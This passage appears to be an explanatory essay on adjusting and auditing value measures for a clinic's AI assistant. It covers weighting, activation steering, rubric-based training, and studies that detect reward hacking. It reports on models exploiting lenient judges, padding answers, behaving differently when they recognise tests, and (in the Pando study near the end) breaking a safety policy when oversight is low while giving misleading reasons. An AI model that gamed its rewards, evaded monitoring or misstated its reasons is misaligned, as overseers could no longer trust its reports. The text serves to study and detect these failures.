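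The independent sliders also hid some conflicts between values, as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a user sets "Tradition" to 1 and leaves "Novelty" at 0. A post rated 5 for tradition then ranks above a post rated 6 for novelty. If she raises "Novelty" to 1, the second post overtakes the first, although the "Tradition" slider hasn't moved. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also report that people tended not to raise opposing values together, but the correlation is weak (−0.15), and under the formula they print, a negative sign would mean the opposite. Giving users a fixed number of points to divide among the values would make the conflict visible, because users could raise one value only by lowering another.

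### Training one model to follow adjustable weights

Developers who train a model on several objectives usually fit a reward model for each and combine them in a weighted sum, as *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) explains. If they fix the weights before training, they must train a new model for every new setting. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) avoids this by writing the weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". At each training step, the software picks a set of weights, states them in the prompt and uses them to compute the reward. An answer that scores 0.9 for harmlessness and 0.4 for helpfulness earns 0.80 under that prompt, but only 0.50 if the prompt reverses the percentages. The model can therefore learn to write different answers for different settings.

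Other methods give the same kind of control. *MAVIS* (2025) describes Rewarded Soups, in which the developer trains one model per objective and averages their parameters in the proportions a user wants. *UniARM* (2026) leaves the main model unchanged and guides its choice of words with a reward model that receives the user's weights.

Unlike re-ranking, these methods can produce a reply that wasn't among the drafts. But a weight in a prompt is an instruction the model has learned to follow, so arithmetic no longer guarantees its effect. The clinic would have to set respect to 10%, 20%, 30% and so on, have nurses grade the replies, and check whether the replies become more respectful at each step. The developer also has to choose the objectives before training, so adding a privacy setting later would mean training the model again.

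### Rewriting the specification

Adjusting the weights changes how much respect counts, but not how the clinic defines it. If patients complain that replies list their options in a contemptuous tone, someone has to rewrite the rubric, and the developer can then retrain the assistant on it.

Retraining the assistant on rewritten criteria is the slowest correction and the hardest to predict. Training can alter behaviour that the new text never mentions, and the assistant may learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion without serving its purpose. There is some evidence that rewriting works, since the model trained on principles the public chose through Polis showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own. Before paying for a training run, the clinic can test the new wording by adding it to the assistant's instructions. If the replies don't improve, the wording may be at fault.

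### Shifting a value inside the model

Activation steering changes a model's internal state while it writes. If *h* is the list of numbers that represents the text at one layer of the network, the software replaces it with

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

where *v* is a direction associated with a value and *α* sets how hard to push. A negative *α* pushes away from the value. To find *v*, researchers typically collect responses that express the value and responses that don't, then subtract the average internal state of the second group from that of the first. Pairs of this kind can also serve as training data. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses contrasting answers for each of Schwartz's values both to build vectors and to fine-tune a model.

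A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can build one from a plain description of the trait. Developers can use the vector to monitor or change the trait, and may be able to suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident.

*Steering at the Source* (2026) found that text became less coherent as steering grew stronger, and that coherence fell more sharply when the researchers amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed in Qwen2.5-7B, so an auditor who relied on that test would have missed the damage. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) found that traits also interfere with one another. Adding several trait vectors together made the text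 incoherent before the model reached the intended personality. The interference shrank when the researchers trained each new vector with the earlier ones already applied to the model.

*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes vectors for Schwartz's ten values, built from examples written by GPT-4o. At first, the examples of "security" were mostly about digital and financial security, so a vector built from them would partly have captured those topics. The team fixed this by having GPT-4o rewrite each positive example to express the opposite value in the same setting. They then trained a simple classifier to separate the original examples from the rewritten ones, and steered the model only far enough for the classifier to recognise the value.

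The team reports an average relative improvement of 29.6% in how often answers put the intended value first. When three people checked answers from Llama-2-7b-chat, 79% to 87% of the steered answers did so, compared with 30% to 43% when the model was prompted to play someone who held the value.

At first, steering also lowered the model's accuracy on four MMLU subjects from 47.6% to 27.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The team then added a gate, a separate classifier that turns steering on only when a message concerns the value, and accuracy recovered to 45.5%. *PERSONA* (2026) takes a similar approach to personality by predicting how much steering each reply needs. For MMLU questions, the predicted amount was close to zero.

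A gate turns steering off for questions that have nothing to do with values. It would leave steering on for a patient who asks about stopping her sleeping pills, because her question involves values. The reply also has to be medically accurate, and the MMLU result doesn't show how accurate the steered model remains on questions like hers.

### Values that move together

Work from 2026 suggests that a vector named after one value rarely controls only that value. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 21 organisational values, such as confidentiality and innovation. When they contrasted responses that followed all the values relevant to a situation with responses that violated them, the vectors for integrity, compliance and accountability each mostly captured compliance in general and were nearly identical, with cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94 (1 means the same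 direction).

The team then changed the contrast by having the model answer the same scenario twice, once with all the relevant values in its prompt and once with one value left out. They kept a pair of answers only if the model stopped complying with the missing value but still complied with at least half of the others. Similarities between the vectors fell to 0.09–0.45. But steering with only the vectors relevant to each scenario was not consistently better than always adding one combined vector, so separating the vectors hadn't produced independent controls.

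The table shows how often each model complied with every relevant value across 800 workplace scenarios.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| Values listed in the prompt | 67.4% | 72.1% | 60.5% |
| Fine-tuning on compliant answers | 63.8% | 62.0% | 63.5% |
| Steering | 62.4% | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Steering and prompt together | 69.6% | 75.2% | 72.6% |

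For two of the models, listing the values in the prompt produced most of the improvement, and steering added two or three points. Phi improved with steering but not with listing the values alone, and it improved most with both. Fine-tuning brought a statistically clear gain only for Phi, though only one recipe was tested, on small models. The best combination also made results worse on some values, including reliability for Mistral and Phi.

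*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these side effects follow Schwartz's circle. They partly did for vectors built from average differences. Steering towards one value tended to raise its neighbours and lower its opposites, and the similarities between vectors matched the circle with a rank correlation of up to 0.51. Vectors optimised directly for the right answers moved the target value about as well, but their effects on other values were harder to predict. The match was also weaker in models trained to follow instructions, where the best correlation was 0.33. Abootorabi and colleagues count human-like side effects as an advantage. That is true if the clinic wants a coherent character, but the side effects are still a problem if it wants more independence for patients without less attention to rules.

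The broadest measurements cover behaviours rather than values. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open models and had a judge model score 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours tested showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Some effects depended on which behaviour in the pair was steered. In one model, steering towards thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty reduced thoroughness. The similarity between two steering vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference. It explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

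### A procedure for changing one setting

These results show that it is unsafe to change a setting and check only the score it was meant to improve. The clinic could proceed as follows.

1. Choose a target measure and several guard measures, which are scores that must not get worse. The target here is respect. Candour and safety are obvious guards. Reply length should be another, because the main pattern in Ong and colleagues' side effects was a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers.
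2. Write down what will trigger a rollback before seeing any results.
3. Change one setting. The clinic might raise the weight on respect from 0.2 to 0.3. The weights have to add up to 1, so candour falls from 0.3 to about 0.26 and safety from 0.5 to about 0.44. A single change to one weight is also a small cut to the others.
4. Run the old and new versions on the same fresh messages, before any patient receives a reply from the new one.
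5. Score the replies with a measure that played no part in the change. If the judge model chooses between drafts, nurses who don't know which version wrote each reply should do the grading.
6. Look for side effects on the guards, and separately for groups such as older patients or people writing in Spanish.
7. Release the new version to a small share of patients, keep the old one ready, and repeat the checks.

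Mittal and colleagues show why the fifth step matters. The judge model that scored their results had also selected the pairs used to build their vectors, so the vectors might have reflected that judge's biases. A judge model from another company rescored twelve of the runs. It agreed with the first judge on 87.6% of labels (a kappa of 0.54), and all nine comparisons the team checked kept the same direction.

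Suppose 2% of the assistant's current replies are unsafe, and nurses will read 400 replies from the new version to decide whether to roll it back. On average, they will find 8 unsafe replies if the rate is unchanged and 16 if it has doubled. If the clinic rolls back at 12 or more, it will catch a doubling about 87% of the time and roll back a version whose rate is unchanged about 11% of the time. If it waits for a statistically significant difference between 400 old and 400 new replies, it will miss a doubling more than half the time.

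Adding more guards makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent guards that each raise a false alarm 5% of the time, at least one would go off in 64% of harmless changes. The clinic should attach rollback rules to a few serious measures and look more closely when the others move. Ong and colleagues used the unsteered model to predict whether major side effects would raise or lower a behaviour, and they were right in 68% to 78% of cases. Such forecasts can help the clinic decide what to test, but they are too unreliable to replace testing.

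### An option that no weights select

Suppose the assistant has three drafts, each scored on candour and respect. The first (1, 0) is blunt and orders the patient about, the second (0, 1) gives her every choice but hides the risks, and the third (0.45, 0.45) is tolerable on both. Many people would send the third.

No weighted sum will choose the balanced draft. If candour has weight *w* and respect has weight 1 − *w*, the three drafts total *w*, 1 − *w* and 0.45. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is always at least 0.5, so one of the extreme drafts always wins. A user could move the slider from one end to the other and see the software switch from the first draft to the second without ever showing her the third. On a graph, the balanced draft lies below the straight line between the other two, and a weighted sum can never select a point there. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic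 Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that fixed linear weights provably miss trade-offs of this shape.

The simplest alternative is a minimum threshold. If the clinic requires at least 0.4 on both values and then picks the highest total, only the balanced draft qualifies. *MAVIS* describes a training method called MOPO that works on the same principle, improving one objective while keeping each of the others above a threshold. However, a threshold can rule out a draft over a tiny shortfall. A draft scoring 0.39 and 1 would lose to one scoring 0.40 on both. If the clinic set the minimum at 0.5, none of the three drafts would pass, and it would need a fallback, such as sending the message to a nurse.

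Another rule picks the draft whose lowest score is highest. The lowest scores here are 0, 0 and 0.45, so it also picks the balanced draft. But this rule would prefer (0.46, 0.46) to (0.45, 1), losing 0.54 in respect to gain 0.01 in candour. *MATO* (2026) uses a softer version, which shifts weight towards whatever the reply has neglected so far but limits how far the weights can move from the user's settings.

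The clinic could also rescale the scores by taking the square root of each. The balanced draft would then score 0.67 on both values and win for any *w* between 0.33 and 0.67. This treats the step from no respect to some respect as more important than the step from some to full. That may well be right, but it is a value judgment, and patients should have a say in it.

Any threshold has to apply to each reply, not to the monthly average. Otherwise, an assistant that sent the first kind of draft to half its patients and the second kind to the other half would pass. It would average 0.5 on both values, which is higher than an assistant that always sent the balanced draft would score.

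### How much authority the controls give people

The slider study offers some support for the idea that value controls put people in charge. Participants reordered their feeds almost completely, in directions that loosely followed their own values, and could see the effects at once. They could set a preference directly and reverse it, instead of guessing what an algorithm would learn from a "like".

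However, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also watched 13 people use the sliders while thinking aloud, and several struggled to predict what a slider would do. One turned up "Achievement" to get posts about AI. Another cared about nature but turned that slider down because she expected discussions of it on Twitter to go badly. These uses are sensible, but they mean that a setting can't be read as a statement of what someone values. The labels could also mislead people. The "Respect" slider stood for interpersonal conformity, defined as avoiding upsetting or harming others. A patient who raised a slider with that meaning might get gentler replies but no more choice.

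Even someone who understood every slider could control only what the designers offered. The research team chose Schwartz's values, renamed several with help from a cultural psychologist, and wrote the instructions for GPT-4o, while X chose the posts. In the clinic, patients can't turn up privacy because no measure for it exists, and they can't get a reply that neither draft contains. The people who decide which values to offer, how to define them and which drafts to include have more influence than those who move the sliders.

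Individuals shouldn't control everything either. A patient who set safety to zero might receive advice that no doctor would defend, so the clinic needs a minimum that she can't lower. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest using democratic methods to limit how far each user can reshape a feed, for example by preventing anyone from completely muting a competing value. A panel of patients and nurses could set the clinic's minimums. The panel would have more authority than any slider provides if it could also add a measure to the library, inspect drafts the software rejected, and order a rollback without the developer's consent.

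## How measured values are gamed and how to detect it

Reward hacking is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical relationships broke down when governments tried to use them to set policy. Several mechanisms can cause this, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

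### Choosing the highest score

The simplest mechanism needs no training. Suppose the clinic's software picks the draft with the highest respect score, and each score is the draft's true value plus an error:

score = value + error

Let value and error be independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A draft that scores 3 may be very respectful, or the judge model may have made an error in its favour. Since value and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of the score:

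expected value = score × var(value) / (var(value) + var(error)) = 3 × 1/2 = 1.5

The draft is still well above average, so the clinic gains by sending it, but only half as much as it would if the score were accurate. If nurses graded the same draft, and their errors were unrelated to the judge's, we would expect them to give it about 1.5.

With errors of this kind, choosing from more drafts keeps improving the reply. But if the judge occasionally makes a huge mistake, choosing from more drafts can make the reply worse. Suppose the judge is perfectly accurate, except that it adds 10 points to the score of any draft containing a certain phrase, which appears in one draft in 1,000. Out of 100 drafts, usually none contains the phrase, and the reply the software sends has an average true value of about 2.3. Out of 10,000 drafts, about ten contain it, and the software sends the best of those, which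 has an average true value of about 1.5.

A score can also track something that often accompanies a value but doesn't cause it. For example, respectful replies are often long. If the developer rewards length, the assistant can pad its replies without adding any options, and length is then no longer a sign of respect.

### Values that the objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem about objectives that omit something people care about. They describe the world by a list of attributes and assume that people always want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The system's objective rewards some attributes and ignores at least one, and the system never stops optimising.

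Under these assumptions, the system eventually pushes every ignored attribute to its lowest possible level, because any resources still used to maintain it could instead increase a rewarded attribute. The theorem gives a condition under which this makes people worse off without limit, provided the ignored attribute can fall far enough. For every level of overall benefit, the achievable states that reach that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that no gain in the rewarded attributes can make up for an unlimited loss in an ignored one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

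Suppose a developer can divide 7 units of effort between safety (*x*) and respect (*y*). A reply is worth ln *x* + ln *y* to patients, but the reward counts only safety.

| Safety (*x*) | Respect (*y*) | Worth to patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2.30 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.51 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.79 |
| 6.9 | 0.1 | −0.37 |

The reply's worth falls without limit as respect approaches zero. But the early improvement is real, so a developer who checked on patients only at the start of training would see no reason to stop.

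The conclusion depends on its assumptions. If a reply were worth *x* + *y*, moving effort from respect to safety would not make patients worse off. If a rule kept respect at 2 or above, the worst final state would be worth 2.30, the same as the start. Effort on safety might also improve respect, for example when a clear account of the risks helps a patient choose. And real training stops at some point, perhaps before any harm occurs.

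Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The system could leave unmentioned attributes as they are while it improves the others, but only if it can detect changes in them. Or people could revise the objective during optimisation, before the unmentioned attributes fall too far. The clinic's guard measures and rollback rules partly apply these remedies, but only for values that somebody has thought to list.

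### Two training judges and a panel

Developers now use rubrics as rewards for tasks that have no single correct answer, such as giving medical advice. For each prompt, the model writes several responses, a judge model scores them against the rubric, and training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the gains from this method are real. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and separately on about 19,800 science prompts. They ran each training twice, changing only the judge from a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) to a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three newer models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses on the same rubrics but played no part in training. On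 responses the model wrote before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. For each criterion, let *w* be its weight, let *N* be 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and let *J* be 1 if all three panel members say the response doesn't meet it. Then

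exploitation rate = (sum of *wNJ*) / (sum of *wN*)

Suppose the training judge newly credits four criteria with weights 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the whole panel rejects the criterion with weight 3 and one with weight 1. The rejected criteria have 4 of the 10 points of weight, so the exploitation rate is 40%.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
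| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Using a larger model did not protect against gaming. With the weak medical judge, the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate covers only new credit, so 65% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the model's total score was false. By the panel's grading, the medical model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.25 to 0.38, then slipped to 0.36. Its score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. That drop erased about a fifth of the gain (the paper reports a quarter, but its scores give 19%). The weak judge's score kept rising, so a developer who watched only that score would have trained for too long. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319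 and stayed close to it.

The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of responses labeled by medical and science experts, the panel members scored 79 to 81 on an accuracy index where 100 is perfect. The strong judge scored about 80 and the weak judge 75 to 76. The strong judge is still better by the experts' labels, but the gap is much smaller than each judge's agreement with the panel suggests.

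The team used language models to sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36% of them, the judge had given full credit when the response met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it had given credit for something the response didn't state, and in 29% it had accepted the right topic in place of the precise claim. The weak judge produced about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the three causes occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. The clinic's criterion on "the main advantages and drawbacks of each option" is prone to the first kind of error, because a lenient judge might accept a reply that lists only advantages. Splitting it into two criteria would make that mistake harder to make.

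The clinic may not need to train on its rubric. When the team put the rubric in the original medical model's instructions, the panel scored its responses 0.75, about twice the model's best score after training with the weak judge. Each medical prompt had its own rubric, so a new question would not have one, but the clinic uses the same respect rubric for every message the measure covers.

### When the rubric is incomplete

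A better judge corrects only mistakes in applying the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts, but judges drawn from the same three models preferred the original's on 78.4% when they didn't have the rubrics. The table shows the judges' average ratings without rubrics, from 1 to 7.

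| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward including things. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained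 more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many presence criteria a response met, which suggests that longer responses contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

The clinic's candour rubric has the same weakness. A reply scores 1.0 if it includes the main risk, how likely it is and what the assistant can't know, even if it also contains two false statements about the drug. The clinic could add a criterion for accuracy, but the judge would then have to check facts instead of just checking whether the reply includes a given statement.

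The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because the team didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the decline disappeared. On HealthBench prompts, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24. The paper links this smaller decline to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, which give 22.5% of the weight to errors and unwanted content. But the model never trained on those criteria, so they can't explain why its responses declined less.

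The judges without rubrics also had criteria. Their instructions listed five qualities, including conciseness, and required them to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. No doctors or patients compared the two models' responses. The result shows that a rubric score and an overall judgment can favor different models, but it would be more convincing if people had made the overall judgment.

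### Dropping criteria during training

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes exploiting a rubric as overfitting. A model overfits when it learns the peculiarities of one set of criteria instead of the quality they were meant to represent. One possible remedy is to keep changing the criteria.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. All responses to the same prompt are scored with the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable. Suppose a model learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary because one criterion rewards good organisation. With dropout, this habit earns credit only when that criterion is kept, so training reinforces it less reliably.

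The team tested the method on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses during training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much and had no influence on training, scored responses to separate test prompts. The table gives its scores for the largest model.

| | No dropout | About half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: best score | 31.2 | 31.5 |
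| Medicine: average over steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Science: best score | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Science: average over steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600 with dropout and 21.5 points without it. Stopping at the peak would have produced a better model than either long run, but the developer would need the more expensive judge, or some substitute, to detect the peak. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse late average than dropping none. Nearly every configuration was run only once, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

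Repeated criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all measure clear organisation and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). The team therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the late average by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Dropout can't add a value that the rubric leaves out, such as accuracy, because over many steps each existing criterion keeps about the same relative weight. The method may also suit long rubrics better than short ones. The medical rubrics averaged about 30 criteria, but the clinic has only five for respect, and it could drop at most two of them because the method always keeps at least three.

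### Repairing a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding gaps in a rubric before training starts. One language model attacks the rubric by writing a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. In one example, the rubric requires naming the capital of France, and the response names Paris but places it in Asia. Another model confirms that the defect is present and matters. A third revises the rubric, and software accepts the revision only if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

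Across nine sets of paired responses in which one response was known to be better, the repaired rubrics scored the better response higher 77.1% of the time, counting ties as half. The best rival method for generating rubrics reached 74.0%, and rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt reached 70.1%. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects without writing a response, so the concrete examples seem to matter. The rubrics hardly grew longer, which suggests that the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

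The team also trained three models with the repaired rubrics, which gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The evidence about reward hacking is only indirect, because the team didn't track whether the training score diverged from a separate measure during training. The advantage held when the comparisons controlled for length and formatting, two common ways of inflating a score. *Rubric Armor* acknowledges that mistakes by the model that confirms defects can end up in the repaired rubric.

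The clinic can do a version of this by hand when it tests its norms with replies that meet all five respect criteria but may still offend. Patients who read those replies might notice defects that the attacking model and the model checking its work would both miss.

### Finding when hacking began

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when a model started to exploit its judge, so it is hard to tell whether a detection method works. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore planted known flaws in the scoring. The researchers took a clean judge's score and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response contained a chosen feature. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, praise for the response itself, and a fixed format. They dated the start of hacking to the point where the bonus had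 clearly raised scores and the feature had become common in high-scoring responses.

Hacking appeared in six of eight training runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It could leave the model worse than it was before training. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and the model trained with a bonus for self-praise ended at 36.1, while training without a planted flaw raised the score to 47.4.

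Models tended to find a shortcut sooner if it was already common in good answers. Blessing phrases were about equally likely in good and bad health answers, and the model began exploiting them at step 68. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the model began exploiting it at step 460. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the clinic should watch phrases already common in respectful replies, such as "the decision is yours".

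The team then gave the training logs to a language model agent, which could see the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores but not the planted bonus. The agent compared early responses with late ones, proposed a possible shortcut, counted how often it occurred and narrowed down when it had spread. The best version found hacking in all six runs and misdated its start by 20 steps on average. Monitors that judged each step in isolation missed three of the six. General-purpose coding agents also found hacking in all six, but dated its start less accurately. Every run contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. Each run also had only one planted flaw, whereas an ordinary judge may have many that overlap.

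Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write responses. They then measure how probable the model finds those same responses with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

If the averages per token are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to write without the rubric as it would with it. When the gap stops closing, further training is probably no longer helping. Over training, this signal correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's rubric score, and in every main run it peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. It can't detect a value that the rubric omits, because the rubric is its standard.

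### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Institutions can game their own measures without training a language model. In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would rank its News Feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg said the change should help people connect with friends and family, which he contrasted with passively reading or watching. Facebook needed a number to represent that connection.

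According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021, Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a significant comment, then adjusted the points for the relationship between the people involved. Before that adjustment, a post with 100 likes would earn 100 points, and one with ten significant comments would earn 300, even if all ten were furious. The metric counted how strongly people responded but not whether the exchange had been good for them.

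Facebook's own researchers found that the system favoured outrage and sensationalism. Publishers and political parties had noticed which posts spread and were changing theirs to match. Misinformation and toxic or violent content were also unusually common among reshared posts. Facebook denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and we can't tell from the documents how much it contributed to them.

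The Washington Post, also using internal documents, reported that Facebook changed the metric in stages, reducing the weight of emoji reactions and, in 2020, cutting the angry reaction's weight to zero. Facebook also stopped giving civic and health posts a boost for being likely to spread through long chains of reshares. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend that change widely if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. By then, the company was judging repairs to the metric by whether they lowered it, an example of what Nguyen calls value capture.

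### Signs that an auditor can look for

An auditor at the clinic can look for four signs, but each may have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | How to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The training score pulls away from a held-out measure | nurses grade replies from successive versions without knowing which is which | patients now ask about cases on which the graders differ more |
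| Only the listed criteria improve | nurses give an overall judgment without the rubric and check accuracy separately | the rubric targeted the assistant's one real weakness |
| Replies get longer | compare replies of similar length | explaining more options takes more space |
| One phrase or layout spreads | count repeated sentences in early and late replies that scored highly | the phrase is a warning that patients need |

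Changes over time in a held-out measure, one that played no part in training, are more informative than its difference from another measure at a single point. Suppose the judge's average for respect rises from 0.40 to 0.90, while the nurses' average rises only from 0.38 to 0.50, so the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.40. As *Rubric Dropout* points out, a judge that is always too generous by the same amount would produce a constant gap, not a widening one. But a change in the assistant's style could also alter the nurses' errors, for example if they get tired of reading long replies. The auditor should therefore read the replies on which the two measures disagree most, criterion by criterion.

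Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good results on artificial cases don't guarantee the same conduct with patients.

### Keeping audit measures apart from training measures

Once a developer has trained a model on a measure, a high score on that measure is weak evidence that the value has improved. The auditor needs a measure whose errors the model has had no chance to learn. The audit should change the criteria as well as the judge, or ask some graders for an overall judgment without criteria, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that a strong panel of judges still preferred the trained model's responses when it used the training rubric.

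Repeated use can turn an audit measure into a training measure. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of the assistant that are all equally respectful, and each audit score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the developer picks the version with the highest score, that score will be about 0.056 above the true level on average. The auditor can limit the number of attempts and test the chosen version again on fresh messages.

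Keeping the audit measure secret makes it harder to game but also harder to challenge. A patient can't object to a criterion she has never seen, and outsiders can't check whether the measure is valid. A developer who learns only that the assistant failed may not know what to repair. Secrecy also doesn't guarantee independence, since two judge models may share a bias toward long replies.

The clinic could publish its definition of respect, the norms behind it and how it chooses graders, while keeping the test messages and the judge's exact instructions private until the audit is over. It would then release them and write new ones for the next audit. A panel of patients and nurses could inspect the private material beforehand. This is more expensive than reusing one test, and scores from different audits would not be directly comparable unless the clinic also ran the old assistant on the new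 messages.

Some measures need less secrecy because knowing them doesn't make them much easier to game. For example, the clinic could phone a random sample of patients a week later and ask what options they had and who made the decision. An assistant could still influence the patients' answers, but adding "the decision is yours" to every reply would not help a patient name an alternative the assistant never mentioned.

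## Comparing value measures with other ways of inspecting AI

Phoning patients a week later can show the clinic whether they had a real choice, but not why the assistant left an option out. Researchers can look for that reason in the input (feature attribution), in the reasoning a model writes down (chain-of-thought monitoring), or in the numbers the network computes along the way (internal analysis). They can also explain a model with a short set of rules that imitates it, or by comparing one case with a similar one.

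### Feature attribution

Feature attribution shows which parts of an input affected the output. Suppose the clinic's software scores each message from 0 to 1 for urgency, and a message that mentions chest pain and breathlessness gets 0.9. The same message would get 0.4 if it mentioned only chest pain, 0.3 if it mentioned only breathlessness, and 0.1 if it mentioned neither.

SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value from game theory, adds the phrases in every possible order and averages what each contributes. Chest pain adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its share is 0.45. Breathlessness adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its share is 0.35. The shares add up to 0.8, the whole difference between 0.1 and 0.9. LIME instead makes many copies of the message with different words deleted and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted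 sum to the scores, giving more influence to copies closer to the original, and uses the weights in that sum as the explanation.

SHAP's shares always add up, but they depend on what the software puts in place of a missing phrase, and the altered message may be unlike anything in the model's training data. LIME's weighted sum is an approximation, and it fits badly when phrases reinforce each other, as they do here. A nurse could use either method to spot a suspicious influence, such as a large share for the word "widow", but she would still have to judge whether the influence was wrong, and the developer would have to change the model. Both methods also suit a single score better than a long reply, where every word would need its own set of shares.

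### A model's written reasoning

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. It shows the reasons the model gives, and anyone who can follow the text can use it. A person or another model can also monitor the text as it appears and stop an action before it happens, which isn't possible with a score on a finished reply. But the stated reasons may not be what produced the answer.

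*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an investigator could predict a model's decisions when the model's stated reasons were accurate, absent or misleading. The team trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions using a hidden rule based on some of ten named fields. In the paper's illustration of one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and its real rule depends on whether oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some copies were trained to state their real rule, some to give no reasons, and some to cite unrelated fields, such as whether the user had authorisation. An AI investigator then saw ten decisions, usually with the output of one inspection tool, and predicted the model's decisions on other inputs. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly.

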